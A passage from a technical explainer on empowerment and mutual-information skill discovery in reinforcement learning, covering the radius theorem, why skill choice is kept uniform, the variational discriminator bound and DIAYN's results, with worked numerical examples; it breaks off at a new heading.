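The divergence is the average extra surprise for someone who expects q when the outcomes follow p. In the two-door corridor, "go right" reaches its door with probability 0.9. For an observer who expects each door half the time, the divergence is 0.531 bits. For one who expects 0.9 and 0.1 when the two doors are equally likely, it is 0.737 bits. Because swapping the distributions can change its value, the divergence is not a distance in the everyday sense, but it is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same.

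The figure of 0.531 bits is also the corridor's mutual information. In general, mutual information is the average divergence of the skills' occupancies from their overall average:

I(Z;S₊) = Σ_z p(z) D(p_z‖p̄),

where p_z is the occupancy of skill z and p̄ is the average of these occupancies, weighted by p(z).

With three states, an occupancy consists of three numbers that add up to one, so it is a point in a triangle. Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021), in *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, study policies in this way. Any blend of two reachable occupancies is itself the occupancy of some policy. The reachable occupancies therefore fill a shape with flat sides and corners, called a polytope. Ji and colleagues prove that the empowerment of the start state is the radius of this shape:

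E(s₀) = min_q max_p D(p‖q),

where p runs over the reachable occupancies and q over all distributions of states. It is like choosing a site for a fire station so that the furthest house is as near as possible. The best site is the average occupancy of the agent's optimal skills, and empowerment is the divergence of the furthest occupancy from it.

The proof has four steps.

1. For any q, the average divergence of the skills from q is Σ_z p(z) D(p_z‖q) = I(Z;S₊) + D(p̄‖q). This follows from writing log(p_z/q) as log(p_z/p̄) + log(p̄/q) and taking averages.
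2. The last term is never negative, so the mutual information is at most the average divergence from q, and hence at most the largest. This holds for every choice of skills and every q, so empowerment cannot exceed the radius.
3. Now take an optimal set of skills, with average q*. If some reachable occupancy had a divergence from q* greater than the empowerment, the agent could shift a little probability onto a skill with that occupancy and raise the mutual information. But the mutual information is already at its maximum. No reachable occupancy is therefore further from q* than the empowerment, so the radius cannot exceed the empowerment either.
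4. The average divergence of the skills from q* equals the empowerment, and no single one is larger. Every skill that the agent uses must therefore lie at exactly that divergence.

In the ring, the average gives each cell a probability of 1/5, and a skill that gives two cells a probability of 1/2 has a divergence of log₂(5/2) from it. The average is less even for the robot from the last section, which could "stay" or "step". At its optimum it chose "step" 40 per cent of the time, so the average gives the old place a probability of 0.8 and the new one 0.2. Both actions then have a divergence of 0.322 bits, which is the capacity. If the robot had another action that moved it a quarter of the time, a blend of the other two, its divergence would be only 0.01 bits, so the optimal robot would never use it.

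The same holds for blends in general. A blend diverges less from q* than the furthest occupancy in it does, so the optimal skills lie at the corners of the polytope. Eysenbach and colleagues had already shown that these skills lie at the corners and diverge equally from q*. They had also linked maximum mutual information to the smallest radius, and they took that link from a textbook result on channel capacity. Ji and colleagues let the start state vary, so that states can be compared by their radii, and extend the proof to continuous states.

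### A limit on the number of distinct skills

The equal divergences also limit how many different skills an optimal agent uses. With |S| states, the average occupancy has |S| − 1 free numbers, because its entries must add up to one. The radius is also unknown, which makes |S| unknowns in total. Each skill in use adds an equation, since its divergence from the average must equal the radius. More than |S| different skills would give more equations than unknowns, which in general have no solution. Eysenbach and colleagues conclude that maximizing mutual information gives at most |S| distinct skills.

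Eysenbach and colleagues assume that the corners of the polytope are not "concyclic", meaning that no unusually large group of them lies at the same divergence from one point. Symmetric environments can break this assumption, and an optimal agent may then use more than |S| skills. But it never needs to, because some choice of at most |S| of those skills has the same average, and so the same mutual information. The optimum can also use fewer than |S| skills, as in their example with three states and only two skills.

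A grid with 25 cells and five actions has 5²⁵, or about 3 × 10¹⁷, policies that always take the same action in the same cell. This limit means that the optimum needs at most 25 of them, so an agent with a million skill labels would have many labels for the same behaviour. Distinct skills may still be hard to tell apart. The ring uses all five of its skills, but their effective number is only 2.5.

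The analysis assumes that the agent can adjust each skill separately. A neural network that shares parameters among skills may be unable to produce some occupancies, and Eysenbach and colleagues leave open whether agents with such networks learn fewer skills in practice.

### Central states and doorways

Ji and colleagues call a state central when the polytope of occupancies reachable from it has a large radius. In an open grid, such a state is also in the physical middle, but in other environments it can be elsewhere. In one experiment, an agent starts at the bottom of a hallway in a 5 × 5 grid. A key is at the top of the hallway, and the agent cannot enter the areas beyond the hallway without it. They computed the empowerment of every state, where a state includes whether the agent has the key, and trained a policy with empowerment as its reward. The agent walked up the hallway, picked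 up the key and returned to the middle of the grid.

The middle square has a higher value when the agent has the key than when it doesn't, even though the agent could fetch the key from there at any time. Without the key, every skill that uses the areas beyond the hallway has to begin by fetching it. From the bottom of the hallway, this takes four moves and a pick-up. With the discount factor of 0.99 that Ji and colleagues used, these five steps make up about 5 per cent of the occupancy of each such skill, and the skills look the same during them.

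The computed values are lower bounds because the experiment may not have found every corner of the polytope. For each start state, it searched for corners in 1,000 random directions and calculated the capacity over those it found. The theorem proves that empowerment is a radius, but not that the state with the largest radius lies in the middle of a map. The evidence for that comes from small grids like this one.

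Ji and colleagues explain the high values of doorways with a lemma about hitting times. Imagine that the agent runs a skill from s₀ until the clock stops, notes the state, and returns to s₀ to try again. If each attempt ends in state s₊ with probability p, the agent needs 1/p attempts on average to get there. Compare an agent that draws a new skill for every attempt with one that keeps to a single skill z. The logarithm of the ratio between their average numbers of attempts is

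log₂ [1/p(s₊)] − log₂ [1/p(s₊|z)] = log₂ [p(s₊|z)/p(s₊)].

This saving, measured on a logarithmic scale and averaged over skills and the states they lead to, equals the mutual information. Empowerment is therefore the largest average saving an agent can get by committing to a skill.

An agent stands at a junction with doors to four rooms, each one move away, and γ = 0.9. If it picks a door at random on each attempt, it ends up in a given room with probability 0.225 and needs 4.44 attempts on average. If it always takes the right door, it needs 1.11. That is a quarter as many attempts, which is worth 2 bits. In the tenth of cases where the clock stops at the junction, committing to a door doesn't shorten the search, so the average is 1.8 bits. If the agent starts in a dead end three steps before the junction, the same four skills give only 1.31 bits, because the clock more often stops before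 they lead to different rooms.

The lemma holds in every state, so it explains why a doorway has high empowerment but does not prove that doorways always have the highest value. Where empowerment is high also depends on the horizon. Ji and colleagues placed the gap in the dividing wall of their 8 × 8 grid either in the centre or in a corner. The central gap had high empowerment at both discount factors they tried. With the gap in the corner and γ = 0.5, the high values were in the middle of each half of the grid, and they moved to the gap only at γ = 0.95. At γ = 0.5 the horizon is usually too short for the agent to get far enough beyond a doorway for its choice of side to matter.

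Returning to s₀ after every attempt is artificial, since an agent normally continues from wherever its last skill ended. Ji and colleagues therefore define a variant in which the agent continues from that state and picks a new skill each time the clock stops. The quantity saved is then the temporal distance, a discounted measure of how long it takes to get from one state to another. This measure also works in continuous spaces. On the same divided grids, the variant again had high values at the gaps.

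## Why a uniform choice of skills maximises option entropy, and when that is not enough

The last section described the best skills an agent could have in a given state. A new agent has only labels for skills, and at first it behaves in much the same way whichever label it picks. In their 2019 survey, Aubret and colleagues argue that such an agent can become more empowered by learning. Choosing among indistinguishable options gives it no control over its environment, but it gains control once each option leads to different states from the others. Because it can do this without moving to a better place, they think the issue is which options would increase its empowerment, rather than which states offer the most empowerment.

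They then put the argument in terms of entropy. For an agent that picks skill Z in state s and ends up in state S',

I(Z;S'|s) = H(Z|s) − H(Z|s,S').

The argument has three steps.

1. The option entropy H(Z|s) is as large as possible when the agent picks its skills uniformly.
2. The remaining uncertainty H(Z|s,S'), which is what an observer still doesn't know about the skill after seeing the end state, falls as the skills become distinguishable.
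3. The mutual information therefore rises, and with it the agent's empowerment, at least "from the option policy point of view".

The phrase in step 3 limits the claim to the influence the agent has through its choice of skill. Whether increasing this information always increases empowerment is a separate question.

Aubret and colleagues write the option entropy as H(o|s), where o is the option. Their general formulas for empowerment use H(a|s), where a can be a whole sequence of actions that the agent picks at once. The two are the same quantity if the agent's "action" is to pick a skill, but not if a means a single motor command. An agent that picks evenly among four skills has an option entropy of 2 bits even if each skill fixes every motor command in advance.

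### The entropy of the choice

Step 1 follows from the divergence in the last section. Suppose the agent has K skills, and let u be the uniform distribution, which gives each skill a probability of 1/K. The divergence of the agent's own distribution p from u is

D(p‖u) = Σ_z p(z) log₂ [p(z)/(1/K)] = log₂ K − H(Z),

so H(Z) = log₂ K − D(p‖u). The option entropy falls short of log₂ K by exactly the divergence from uniform. That divergence is never negative, because ln x is at most x − 1 for every positive x, with equality only at x = 1. Putting x = u(z)/p(z) and averaging over p gives

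Σ_z p(z) ln [u(z)/p(z)] ≤ Σ_z [u(z) − p(z)] ≤ 0,

and the left-hand side is minus the divergence in nats. It is zero only when p and u are the same. In the first section, an agent picked four skills with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, which gave an entropy of 1.75 bits. Its divergence from uniform is the missing 0.25 bits.

A uniform choice does maximise option entropy, but that entropy depends only on the probabilities and the number of labels. If an agent gave each of its skills a second label and chose evenly among the doubled set, its option entropy would rise by 1 bit. The uncertainty remaining after seeing the result would also rise by 1 bit, since nobody could tell which of the two labels the agent had picked, so the mutual information would stay the same. Gregor and colleagues used 30 options in one of their grid experiments, and Eysenbach and colleagues typically used 50 skills.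 Their agents had option entropies of 4.91 and 5.64 bits respectively before any training, and these values are upper limits on the mutual information they could achieve.

### What changes as skills become distinguishable

Suppose an agent picks evenly among four skills, and there are four end states, one for each skill. At first every skill leads to every state equally often. After some training, each skill reaches its own state with probability 0.7 and each of the other three with probability 0.1. An observer who sees the end state then gives the matching skill a probability of 0.7 and each of the others 0.1, so the remaining uncertainty is

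0.7 × 0.515 + 3 × 0.1 × 3.322 = 1.36 bits.

The mutual information is 2 − 1.36 = 0.64 bits. If further training raises the probabilities to 0.97 and 0.01, the remaining uncertainty falls to 0.24 bits and the information rises to 1.76. The option entropy is 2 bits throughout:

| Chance of reaching own state | Remaining uncertainty | Mutual information | Effective number of skills |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
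| 0.25 | 2 bits | 0 bits | 1 |
| 0.4 | 1.92 bits | 0.08 bits | 1.06 |
| 0.7 | 1.36 bits | 0.64 bits | 1.56 |
| 0.97 | 0.24 bits | 1.76 bits | 3.38 |
| 1 | 0 bits | 2 bits | 4 |

Early progress adds little information. An observer who guesses right 40 per cent of the time, instead of 25 per cent, has gained less than a tenth of a bit.

Choosing skills uniformly prevents the agent from lowering the remaining uncertainty simply by favouring one skill. Suppose the agent whose skills succeed with probability 0.7 picks one skill 97 per cent of the time and each of the others 1 per cent of the time. The remaining uncertainty is then only 0.19 bits, less than for the well-trained skills in the table, but the observer could usually guess the skill without looking. The option entropy has fallen to 0.24 bits, and the mutual information is 0.05 bits. Unless the option entropy is fixed, a fall in the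 remaining uncertainty doesn't prove that the skills have become more distinguishable.

The agent must also change what its skills do, because improving the model it trains to guess the skill from the end state only makes its estimate of the mutual information more accurate. If the skills succeed with probability 0.7, the mutual information is 0.64 bits however good the model is. The agent would estimate zero bits with a model that always gives each skill a probability of ¼, and 0.64 bits with a perfect model.

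### Random actions and varied states

A skill can include random actions, and their entropy is a different quantity from the option entropy. Eysenbach and colleagues deliberately reward it. Their method is known as DIAYN, from the initials of their title, and it maximizes

I(S;Z) + H(A|S) − I(A;Z|S),

where S is a state that the agent visits and A is its action there. The states should reveal the skill, and the actions should be varied overall. The subtracted term discourages skills that differ only in actions an observer cannot see, such as how hard a robot arm grips a cup that doesn't move. Writing out each piece as a difference of entropies and cancelling H(A|S) gives

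H(Z) − H(Z|S) + H(A|S,Z).

The last term, H(A|S,Z), is the entropy of the actions within a skill.

Random actions can make the outcomes of different skills harder to tell apart. For example, a robot stands between two doors, one step from each, and has the skills "left" and "right". With probability ε it steps the wrong way. If h(ε) is the entropy in bits of a two-way choice with probabilities ε and 1 − ε, the action entropy is h(ε) and the skill gives 1 − h(ε) bits of information about the door. If the objective added the two, a robot that always stepped the right way and one that stepped at random would both score 1 bit. Eysenbach and colleagues found that learning was most stable when they multiplied the action entropy by 0.1. With that weight, the reliable robot scores 1 bit and the random one 0.1.

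A skill can act randomly and still be recognized if it has enough room. If each door led to a large hall, a skill could wander at random inside its own hall and the observer would still know which skill it was. Eysenbach and colleagues include the term because a skill that acts randomly has to keep well away from the states of other skills to stay recognizable. They tested different weights for the term on a simulated point moving in a square box. With a small weight, the skills travelled far in different directions but left large parts of the box unvisited. A larger weight made them visit more varied states, and a still larger one made them hard to tell apart.

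Another analysis considers two skills in an N × N grid, each of which wanders over its own half. The pair is optimal without the action term, and with the full action term it is at most 1/N bits below the optimum. The loss comes from the border, where a skill has to avoid moves into the other half. Other things being equal, the objective therefore favours short borders, such as a doorway between two rooms.

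Choosing skills uniformly maximizes the option entropy H(Z) but does not guarantee a large state entropy H(S'), so a method that fixes the skill distribution may still produce an agent that visits few states. For example, if the objective has no action term, two skills that each stay in a different cell of a 10 × 10 grid score the same as two that each roam over a different half of it, because both pairs have 1 bit of option entropy and 1 bit of mutual information. The roaming pair has 6.64 bits of state entropy, compared with 1 bit for the stationary pair, but 5.64 of those bits remain once the observer knows the skill.

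### When an even choice is not the best one

If the agent keeps its choice uniform, the information rises as its skills become more distinguishable. But a uniform choice doesn't always give the most information. Gregor and colleagues give an example with three options, where the first always leads to state 1 and the other two always lead to state 2. They say that the agent really has two intrinsic options, so it should choose the first option half the time and can divide the other half between the remaining two in any way. This gives 1 bit, whereas choosing evenly among the three options gives 0.918 bits.

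The room in the first section has the same defect. Its four skills lead to the door, the window, the desk and the desk again. The agent can do better than an even choice in more than one way:

| Probabilities (door, window, desk, desk) | Option entropy | Remaining uncertainty | Mutual information |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 | 2 bits | 0.5 bits | 1.5 bits |
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 | 1.918 bits | 0.333 bits | 1.585 bits |
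| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0 | 1.585 bits | 0 bits | 1.585 bits |

The capacity is log₂ 3 = 1.585 bits, because there are three end states and the agent can reach each of them at will. Both distributions that achieve it have less option entropy than the uniform distribution. Lowering the option entropy increases the mutual information here because it lowers the remaining uncertainty by more.

The first step of the radius proof in the last section gives the general rule. If all the skills lie at the full radius from the optimal average q*, an even choice gives

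I = C − D(p̄‖q*),

where C is the capacity and p̄ is the evenly weighted average of the occupancies. In the room, q* gives each end state a probability of 1/3, while p̄ gives them 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. The divergence between these is 0.085 bits, which is exactly the shortfall. A uniform choice loses nothing if every skill has the same divergence from the evenly weighted average. That was true of the four noisy skills in the earlier table, because they all failed equally often and in the same pattern.

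In the room, the agent can't retrain its second desk skill to do something new, because there is no fourth place to end up. Ji and colleagues prove that retraining doesn't always make up the loss, even when no two skills are the same. Their counterexample has a start state, two final states and two skills. In the start state, the agent picks a number a between 0 and 1, and reaches final state 1 with probability βa and final state 2 otherwise. The constant β is the agent's highest possible chance of reaching state 1.

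For a fixed skill distribution, the mutual information is a convex function of the skills' outcome probabilities. Its maximum must therefore be at an extreme, where each skill uses either a = 0 or a = 1. If both skills use the same number, they carry no information, so the best pair has one skill with a = 0 and the other with a = 1. Let p be the probability that the agent picks the skill with a = 1. Then

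I = h(pβ) − p h(β),

and setting the derivative to zero gives the best value,

p* = 1 / [β (1 + 2^(h(β)/β))].

For β = ½, this is 2/5. This is the channel of the robot that could "stay" or "step", for which an even choice gives 0.311 bits and the capacity is 0.322 bits. The proof also shows that an even choice gives at most 0.311 bits, however the agent designs its two skills.

More labels can help, since the agent can give several of them to the same skill:

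| Equally likely labels | Labels used for "step" | Mutual information |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1 | 0.311 bits |
| 3 | 1 | 0.317 bits |
| 4 | 2 | 0.311 bits |
| 5 | 2 | 0.322 bits |

Four labels are no better than two, because the agent can assign a quarter or half of them to "step", but not the two fifths needed to reach the capacity. With five labels, it can assign two to "step" and reach the capacity exactly.

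The losses are small in these examples because the agent has made the best use of its labels. In Ji and colleagues' environment, a uniform choice between two skills gives at least 94 per cent of the capacity for every β. In a deterministic world, a uniform choice never loses more than 0.09 bits compared with the best distribution over the same number of labels, provided the agent can retrain all its skills. Much larger losses occur when it cannot. The agent with 100 actions, 99 of which led to the same state, had a capacity of 1 bit but got only 0.08 bits from a uniform choice. A learner that leaves most of its 100 labels on the same behaviour has a similar problem, which its option entropy of log₂ 100 = 6.64 bits does not reveal.

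### A continuous label

The loss disappears if the label is continuous. The robot can draw a number u uniformly between 0 and 1, then step if u is below 0.4 and stay otherwise. It still draws its label uniformly, but it steps 40 per cent of the time and gets the full 0.322 bits. Ji and colleagues prove that the same method works for any skill distribution.

1. Take any policy and any skill distribution p(z|s₀). There is a function T that turns a uniform label into a skill with that distribution. With numbered skills, the agent can cut the interval from 0 to 1 into pieces of lengths p(1), p(2) and so on, and let T(u) be the number of the piece that contains u.
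2. Define a new policy that treats the label u as the old policy treated the skill T(u).
3. The future state depends on u only through T(u), so the exact value of u inside its piece adds nothing. The new policy therefore gives the same mutual information as the old one.
4. A uniform distribution over labels is itself one of the distributions that the agent could have chosen, so it can't do better than the best. The two maxima are equal.

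The proof assumes that the agent keeps its label for the whole run and that no single label value has positive probability. A bell curve meets the second condition as well as a uniform distribution does, so the result doesn't depend on uniformity.

The relabelled agent's behaviours are not equally likely, and "maximal option entropy" no longer has its usual meaning. A continuous label has infinitely many values, so its ordinary entropy is infinite. Differential entropy, which replaces the sum with an integral, is 0 bits for a uniform label between 0 and 1, and the robot's remaining uncertainty is then −0.322 bits. If the label ran from 0 to 10, these values would be 3.322 and 3.000 bits. The mutual information is 0.322 bits in both cases, but the option entropy depends on the scale of the label.

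Ji and colleagues conclude that skill-learning methods should use continuous uniform labels, and note that leading methods already do. Their result guarantees that a suitable policy exists, but not that an agent will find it. The policy may be any function of the label and the start state, including one that jumps at the label 0.4. A neural network's output tends to change gradually with its input, so the network has to learn such a jump, and labels near the jump may produce a mixture of the two behaviours. When Gregor and colleagues replaced a small set of options with a continuous one, training became harder and only some runs succeeded. In their 2022 survey, Aubret and colleagues also doubt that skills adapt well when the shape of the label space doesn't match that of the environment, such as a disc. They add that continuous labels can show that two skills are similar, whereas the numbers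 assigned to discrete skills can't.

### Why practice kept the choice uniform

If a finite uniform distribution can lose information, the obvious remedy is to learn the distribution too. Gregor and colleagues designed Variational Intrinsic Control to do this. When the end state identified a skill well, the agent increased the probability of picking that skill again. The method worked in simple grids with few options and a linear learning rule, though in one of these grids they kept the choice among the 30 options uniform. It failed with neural networks, which they blamed on the noisy and shifting reward. They got it to work by alternating between training the policy with the reward fixed and updating the reward with the policy fixed. The failure therefore doesn't show that learning the skill distribution was at fault.

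Eysenbach and colleagues compared two versions of their own method, each with 50 skills. One kept the skill distribution p(z) uniform, and the other learned it, as a stand-in for Variational Intrinsic Control. They trained both on three simulated bodies: a two-legged runner called the half cheetah, a cart with a pole to balance, and a car in a valley that must rock back and forth to climb out. They measured how many skills the agent was still using by raising e to the power of the option entropy in nats. This number stayed at 50 with the uniform distribution but fell by a factor of about ten with the learned one.

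They call this the "Matthew Effect", after sociologist Robert Merton's essay on how scientists who already have recognition receive more of it. An agent that picks its most recognizable skills more often also trains them more often. The others get little practice, stay hard to recognize and are picked even less often. Eysenbach and colleagues describe the same problem in earlier systems that learned skills together with a controller for choosing among them. The controller stopped choosing bad skills, so those skills could not improve.

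The rule that they used to update the distribution makes this easier to see. It sets the probability of each skill in proportion to e^ℓ(z), where ℓ(z) is the average log probability that the agent's model assigns to skill z in the states that the skill visits. If the model is perfect, the average in bits is

log₂ p(z) + D(p_z‖p̄),

so the rule multiplies each old probability by 2 to the power of the skill's divergence and rescales. This is step 4 of the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm. When the skills are fixed, repeating it leads to the best possible distribution. During training the skills are not fixed, and the best distribution for half-trained skills can be a bad one for training them.

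Suppose an agent has four skills and four end states. Two skills are trained, and each reaches its own state with probability 0.7 and each other state with probability 0.1. The other two are untrained and reach all four states with equal probability. Choosing evenly among the skills gives 0.26 bits of information between skill and end state. The divergence from the average distribution of end states is 0.44 bits for each trained skill and 0.07 for each untrained one, so one update moves the probability of choosing each skill from 0.25 to 0.28 if it is trained and 0.22 if it is not. If the agent repeated the update with no further training, the probabilities of the untrained skills would approach zero and the information would rise to 0.37 bits. Dropping the untrained pair is therefore correct for the skills as they are. But if the agent then perfects only the remaining two, it gets 1 bit,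 when training all four could have given it 2.

A uniform choice prevents this by giving every skill the same share of the practice. This reason concerns training and would hold even if the uniform distribution never maximised information.

The comparison is weaker evidence than the drop from 50 to a handful suggests. It covers three random seeds per environment, and the version with a learned distribution did not use the original code of Gregor and colleagues. More importantly, the number plotted measures only the option entropy. With a uniform distribution it equals 50 by construction, even if all 50 skills are identical. An imitation test by Eysenbach and colleagues provides better evidence. For each of 600 recorded behaviours from a separate run of their method, the agent picked the skill most likely to have produced the recording, and they measured the distance between the two paths.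 The agent trained with a uniform distribution stayed closest to the recordings, and the one with a learned distribution did poorly. This supports their view that the learned distribution left the agent with a poorer set of behaviours, though the recordings came from the same method that did best.

Aubret and colleagues give another reason in the 2019 survey. They say that the agent can't learn to generate goals without unlearning its skills, so the distribution "has to stay uniform". In their explanation, a network that practises only some skills can forget others it had already learned, whereas in Eysenbach and colleagues' explanation, the neglected skills may never have become any good. A uniform choice protects against both problems.

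Later work largely kept the skill distribution fixed. *IR-VIC* (2019) does this, citing Eysenbach and colleagues, although it builds on the objective of Gregor and colleagues. Božić, Tadić and Nikolić (2022), in *Intrinsically motivated option learning*, compare the original method with two successors that use a fixed uniform distribution. They credit the change with removing an unstable part of the training, since the agent no longer needs a second neural network to choose its options. But the distribution is the same in every state and never improves, so the agent doesn't learn which skill to use where, or how to combine skills into longer plans.

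The option entropy in the argument is H(Z|s), the entropy in a particular state. An agent may have eight skills that lead to eight different places from a junction, while from a dead end one skill leads out and the other seven leave the agent where it is. At the junction, a uniform choice gives 3 bits of mutual information between the skill and the resulting state, which is the capacity there. In the dead end it gives 0.54 bits, although the capacity is 1 bit. Aubret and colleagues make a similar point in their 2022 survey. They note that a uniform choice is hard to use when skills can start from different states, because the agent may not be able to carry out every skill everywhere. Božić and colleagues suspect that a learned distribution would also have given the agent a signal that it was in a bad situation. Where only a few skills could free it, the agent would have had to concentrate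 on those few, and its reward would have fallen along with its option entropy. They did not train such an agent to check this.

An agent could get some of both benefits by training its skills with a uniform choice, so that no skill loses practice, and adjusting the probabilities only after the skills have stopped changing. With fixed skills, the mutual information is a concave function of the probabilities, so the adjustment can't get stuck at a distribution that is only locally best. In the room with two desk skills, the adjustment would raise the information from 1.5 to 1.585 bits, and in the dead end from 0.54 to 1 bit. It would not create a skill that the agent had failed to learn.

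## How an agent learns skills that can be told apart

To make its skills more recognizable, an agent needs to know how recognizable they already are. That depends on the posterior p(z|s'), the probability that the agent was following skill z, given that it ended up in state s'. Calculating this probability exactly requires summing over all the paths that each skill might follow, and a walking robot has far too many to sum. Researchers usually train a neural network, the discriminator q(z|s'), to guess the skill from the state instead.

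### A bound that holds for any guess

Replacing the posterior with the guess gives an estimate of the mutual information that can be too low but never too high.

1. The mutual information is I(Z;S') = H(Z) + E[log₂ p(z|s')], where E is the average over the skills the agent picks and the states they lead to.
2. Replacing p with q changes that average by E[log₂ p(z|s')] − E[log₂ q(z|s')] = Σₛ' p(s') D(p(·|s')‖q(·|s')). The right-hand side is the divergence of the posterior from the guess, averaged over states.
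3. A divergence is never negative, so

I(Z;S') ≥ H(Z) + E[log₂ q(z|s')].

David Barber and Felix Agakov proved in 2003 that the right-hand side is a variational lower bound on the mutual information. The two are equal when the discriminator matches the posterior exactly.

With a bad discriminator, the estimate can be negative. In the last section, each of an agent's four skills reached its own state with probability 0.7, and the skills carried 0.64 bits. Suppose an overconfident discriminator gives the matching skill a probability of 0.97 and each of the others 0.01. The average of log₂ q is then −2.02, and the estimate is −0.02 bits.

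### The reward

The option entropy H(Z) is the average of −log₂ p(z), so the whole bound is the average of a single quantity:

r = log₂ q(z|s') − log₂ p(z).

The agent picks the skill itself, so it can compute r as soon as it reaches s'. If it uses r as its intrinsic reward, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm that raises the average reward also raises the bound.

Suppose an agent picks uniformly at random among 50 skills, so that p(z) is 0.02 and −log₂ p(z) is 5.64 bits. If the agent reaches a state where the discriminator gives the right skill a probability of 0.9, the reward is −0.15 + 5.64 = 5.49 bits. If the discriminator can't tell the skills apart and gives each a probability of 0.02, the reward is zero. If it favors another skill and gives the right one a probability of only 0.001, the reward is −4.32 bits.

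With a uniform choice, the second term is a constant 5.64 bits for every skill, so it doesn't affect which states are more rewarding than others. Eysenbach and colleagues keep it because some episodes can end early, such as when a simulated one-legged robot falls. Without the constant, the reward is log₂ q, which is never above zero, so the robot would lose least by falling over at once. With it, the reward is positive whenever the discriminator does better than chance, so the robot gains by staying up. They note that the constant can be left out for tasks like the car in the valley, where a quick end to the episode is desirable.

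### The training loop

DIAYN trains the policy and the discriminator together. Each round has five steps.

1. The agent draws a skill z from the uniform distribution and keeps it for the whole episode, which lasts at most 1,000 steps.
2. At each step, the policy network receives the state and the skill label, and the agent draws an action from π(a|s,z).
3. The environment moves to a new state s', and the agent computes the reward r.
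4. The agent updates its policy to earn more reward. DIAYN uses soft actor-critic, a reinforcement learning algorithm that also favours random actions.
5. The agent updates the discriminator to give the skill it actually followed a higher probability in the states it visited.

Steps 4 and 5 both push log₂ q(z|s') up, so the two networks are trained towards a shared goal, unlike systems in which one network is trained to cause errors in another. With 20 skills on the half cheetah, Eysenbach and colleagues found that the discriminator's score kept rising through training, while the entropy of the actions soon levelled off.

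The skills are indistinguishable at first and separate because the training loop amplifies accidental differences. Suppose an agent in a corridor has two skills, A and B. By chance, A ends at the right 55 per cent of the time and B 45 per cent. A well-trained discriminator then gives A a probability of 0.55 at the right end and 0.45 at the left. An agent following A gets a reward of 0.14 bits at the right end and −0.15 at the left, so it has a small incentive to go right more often. Once A ends at the right 90 per cent of the time and B ends at the left 90 per cent of the time, the rewards for A are 0.85 and −2.32 bits. The incentive, which is the difference between the two rewards, has grown from 0.29 to 3.17 bits. Later researchers blamed much of the method's trouble on the incentive being weakest at the start, when the agent most needs it.

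### What the discriminator sees

Between 2015 and 2020, several research groups built methods on this bound, starting with Shakir Mohamed and Danilo Rezende in 2015. Their agent picks a fixed sequence of actions, and a network learns to infer the sequence from the state it led to. Binas, Ozair and Bengio (2019), in *The Journey is the Reward*, class this method as open-loop, whereas the options of Variational Intrinsic Control are closed-loop.

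In Variational Intrinsic Control, the discriminator uses the states where an option started and ended. The reward is zero until the last step, so the agent has to learn which of its earlier actions helped. DIAYN's discriminator uses each state along the way, which gives the agent a reward at every step. SNN4HRL, which Carlos Florensa, Yan Duan and Pieter Abbeel published in 2017, uses some aspect of the path, such as the robot's position, and adds the information reward to a task reward. VALOR, by Joshua Achiam and colleagues, gives its discriminator the whole path. The method learned 10 skills, or up to 100 with a curriculum that added skills as the discriminator improved.

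| Method | What the agent picks | What the learned model sees | What it predicts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mohamed and Rezende, 2015 | Action sequence | First and last state | The actions |
| Variational Intrinsic Control, 2016 | Option | First and last state | The option |
| SNN4HRL, 2017 | Skill | Some aspect of the path | The skill |
| DIAYN, 2018 | Skill | Each state separately | The skill |
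| VALOR, 2018 | Skill | Whole path | The skill |
| DADS, 2020 | Skill | Current state and skill | The next state |

The discriminator's input determines which behaviours count as different. For example, two skills might circle a track in opposite directions and stop where they started. If the state contains only the position, a discriminator can tell them apart when it sees the whole path, but not when it sees only the last state or each state separately.

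Binas and colleagues tested a discriminator with a memory of past images. Their environment is a 9 × 9 pixel image with three movable patches. The agent applies a force to every pixel, and a patch moves only when enough of the forces on it point the same way, so uncoordinated actions usually have no effect. The agent picked one of 256 labels and tried to make the discriminator identify it. After training, this took a median of 9 steps. A baseline took 179, about the same as random guessing. In one run, the agent produced the same image twice while following different labels, and the discriminator still identified both because the preceding images differed.

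DADS, by Archit Sharma and colleagues, is the only method in the table that uses the information formula written in terms of states. Its model predicts the next state from the current state and the skill, and the reward is

r = log₂ [q(s'|s,z) / average of q(s'|s,zᵢ)],

where the average runs over skills zᵢ that the agent draws at random. If the model gives the next state a probability of 0.8 under the agent's own skill and 0.1 on average, the reward is 3 bits. If all skills make that state equally likely, the reward is zero.

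### What DIAYN learned

Eysenbach and colleagues started with a point that moves in a square box. Its six skills spread out from the centre into different parts of the box. In a second layout, the point started in a hallway that opened into a large room. All the skills went down the hallway, where the discriminator couldn't tell them apart, and separated in the room. The method can learn such skills because reinforcement learning maximizes the total reward over an episode, and the rewards in the room make up for the lack of them in the hallway.

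The agent learned to balance a pole on a cart and to drive a car out of a valley without being rewarded for either. In the cart task, some skills kept the pole upright, at different places along the track and with different rhythms. In the valley task, some skills got the car out, and they differed in when the car turned round to gather speed.

The harder tests used three simulated robots. The half cheetah learned to run forwards and backwards at various speeds and to do flips. The one-legged hopper learned to balance, hop and dive. The four-legged ant, whose state consists of 111 numbers, learned to jump and to walk along many curved paths, but not to walk in a straight line.

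Eysenbach and colleagues then scored the skills on the standard tasks for these bodies, which reward moving forward quickly. Some hopper skills scored at least 1,000, compared with 1,000 to 3,000 for algorithms trained directly on the task. But a hopper that just stands for the whole episode also gets about 1,000, so a score at the lower end of that range doesn't require hopping. No skill made the ant run straight ahead well enough to score more than 1,000, which is roughly the score for doing nothing.

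They also used the skills as a starting point for learning a task. For each robot, they took the skill with the highest task score and trained it further with the task reward. On all three robots, it improved faster, averaged over five runs, than a network that started from random weights. They didn't count the earlier skill training in this comparison, which is reasonable if many tasks share that training or if only the task reward is hard to obtain. The comparison doesn't show that an agent with a single task would save time overall.

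In another set of tests, a second policy learned which skill to run next. The half cheetah had to clear hurdles 25 centimetres high, placed every 3 metres, and could switch skills every 10 steps. The ant had to visit five waypoints in order, at the corners of a 4-metre square, and could switch every 100 steps. It got one point for each waypoint and no other reward. On both tasks, the agent with skills did better than the standard algorithms soft actor-critic and TRPO, and the exploration method VIME. The ant did better still when the discriminator saw only its centre of mass, so that skills had to differ in where they took the body. This improvement relied on a person knowing that position mattered for the task.

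With the imitation method from the last section, the half cheetah copied recordings of standing upright, flipping and falling on its face. It could not copy a handstand, because the method only picks from a finished set of skills and none of them could reproduce one.

### Goals from a learned region

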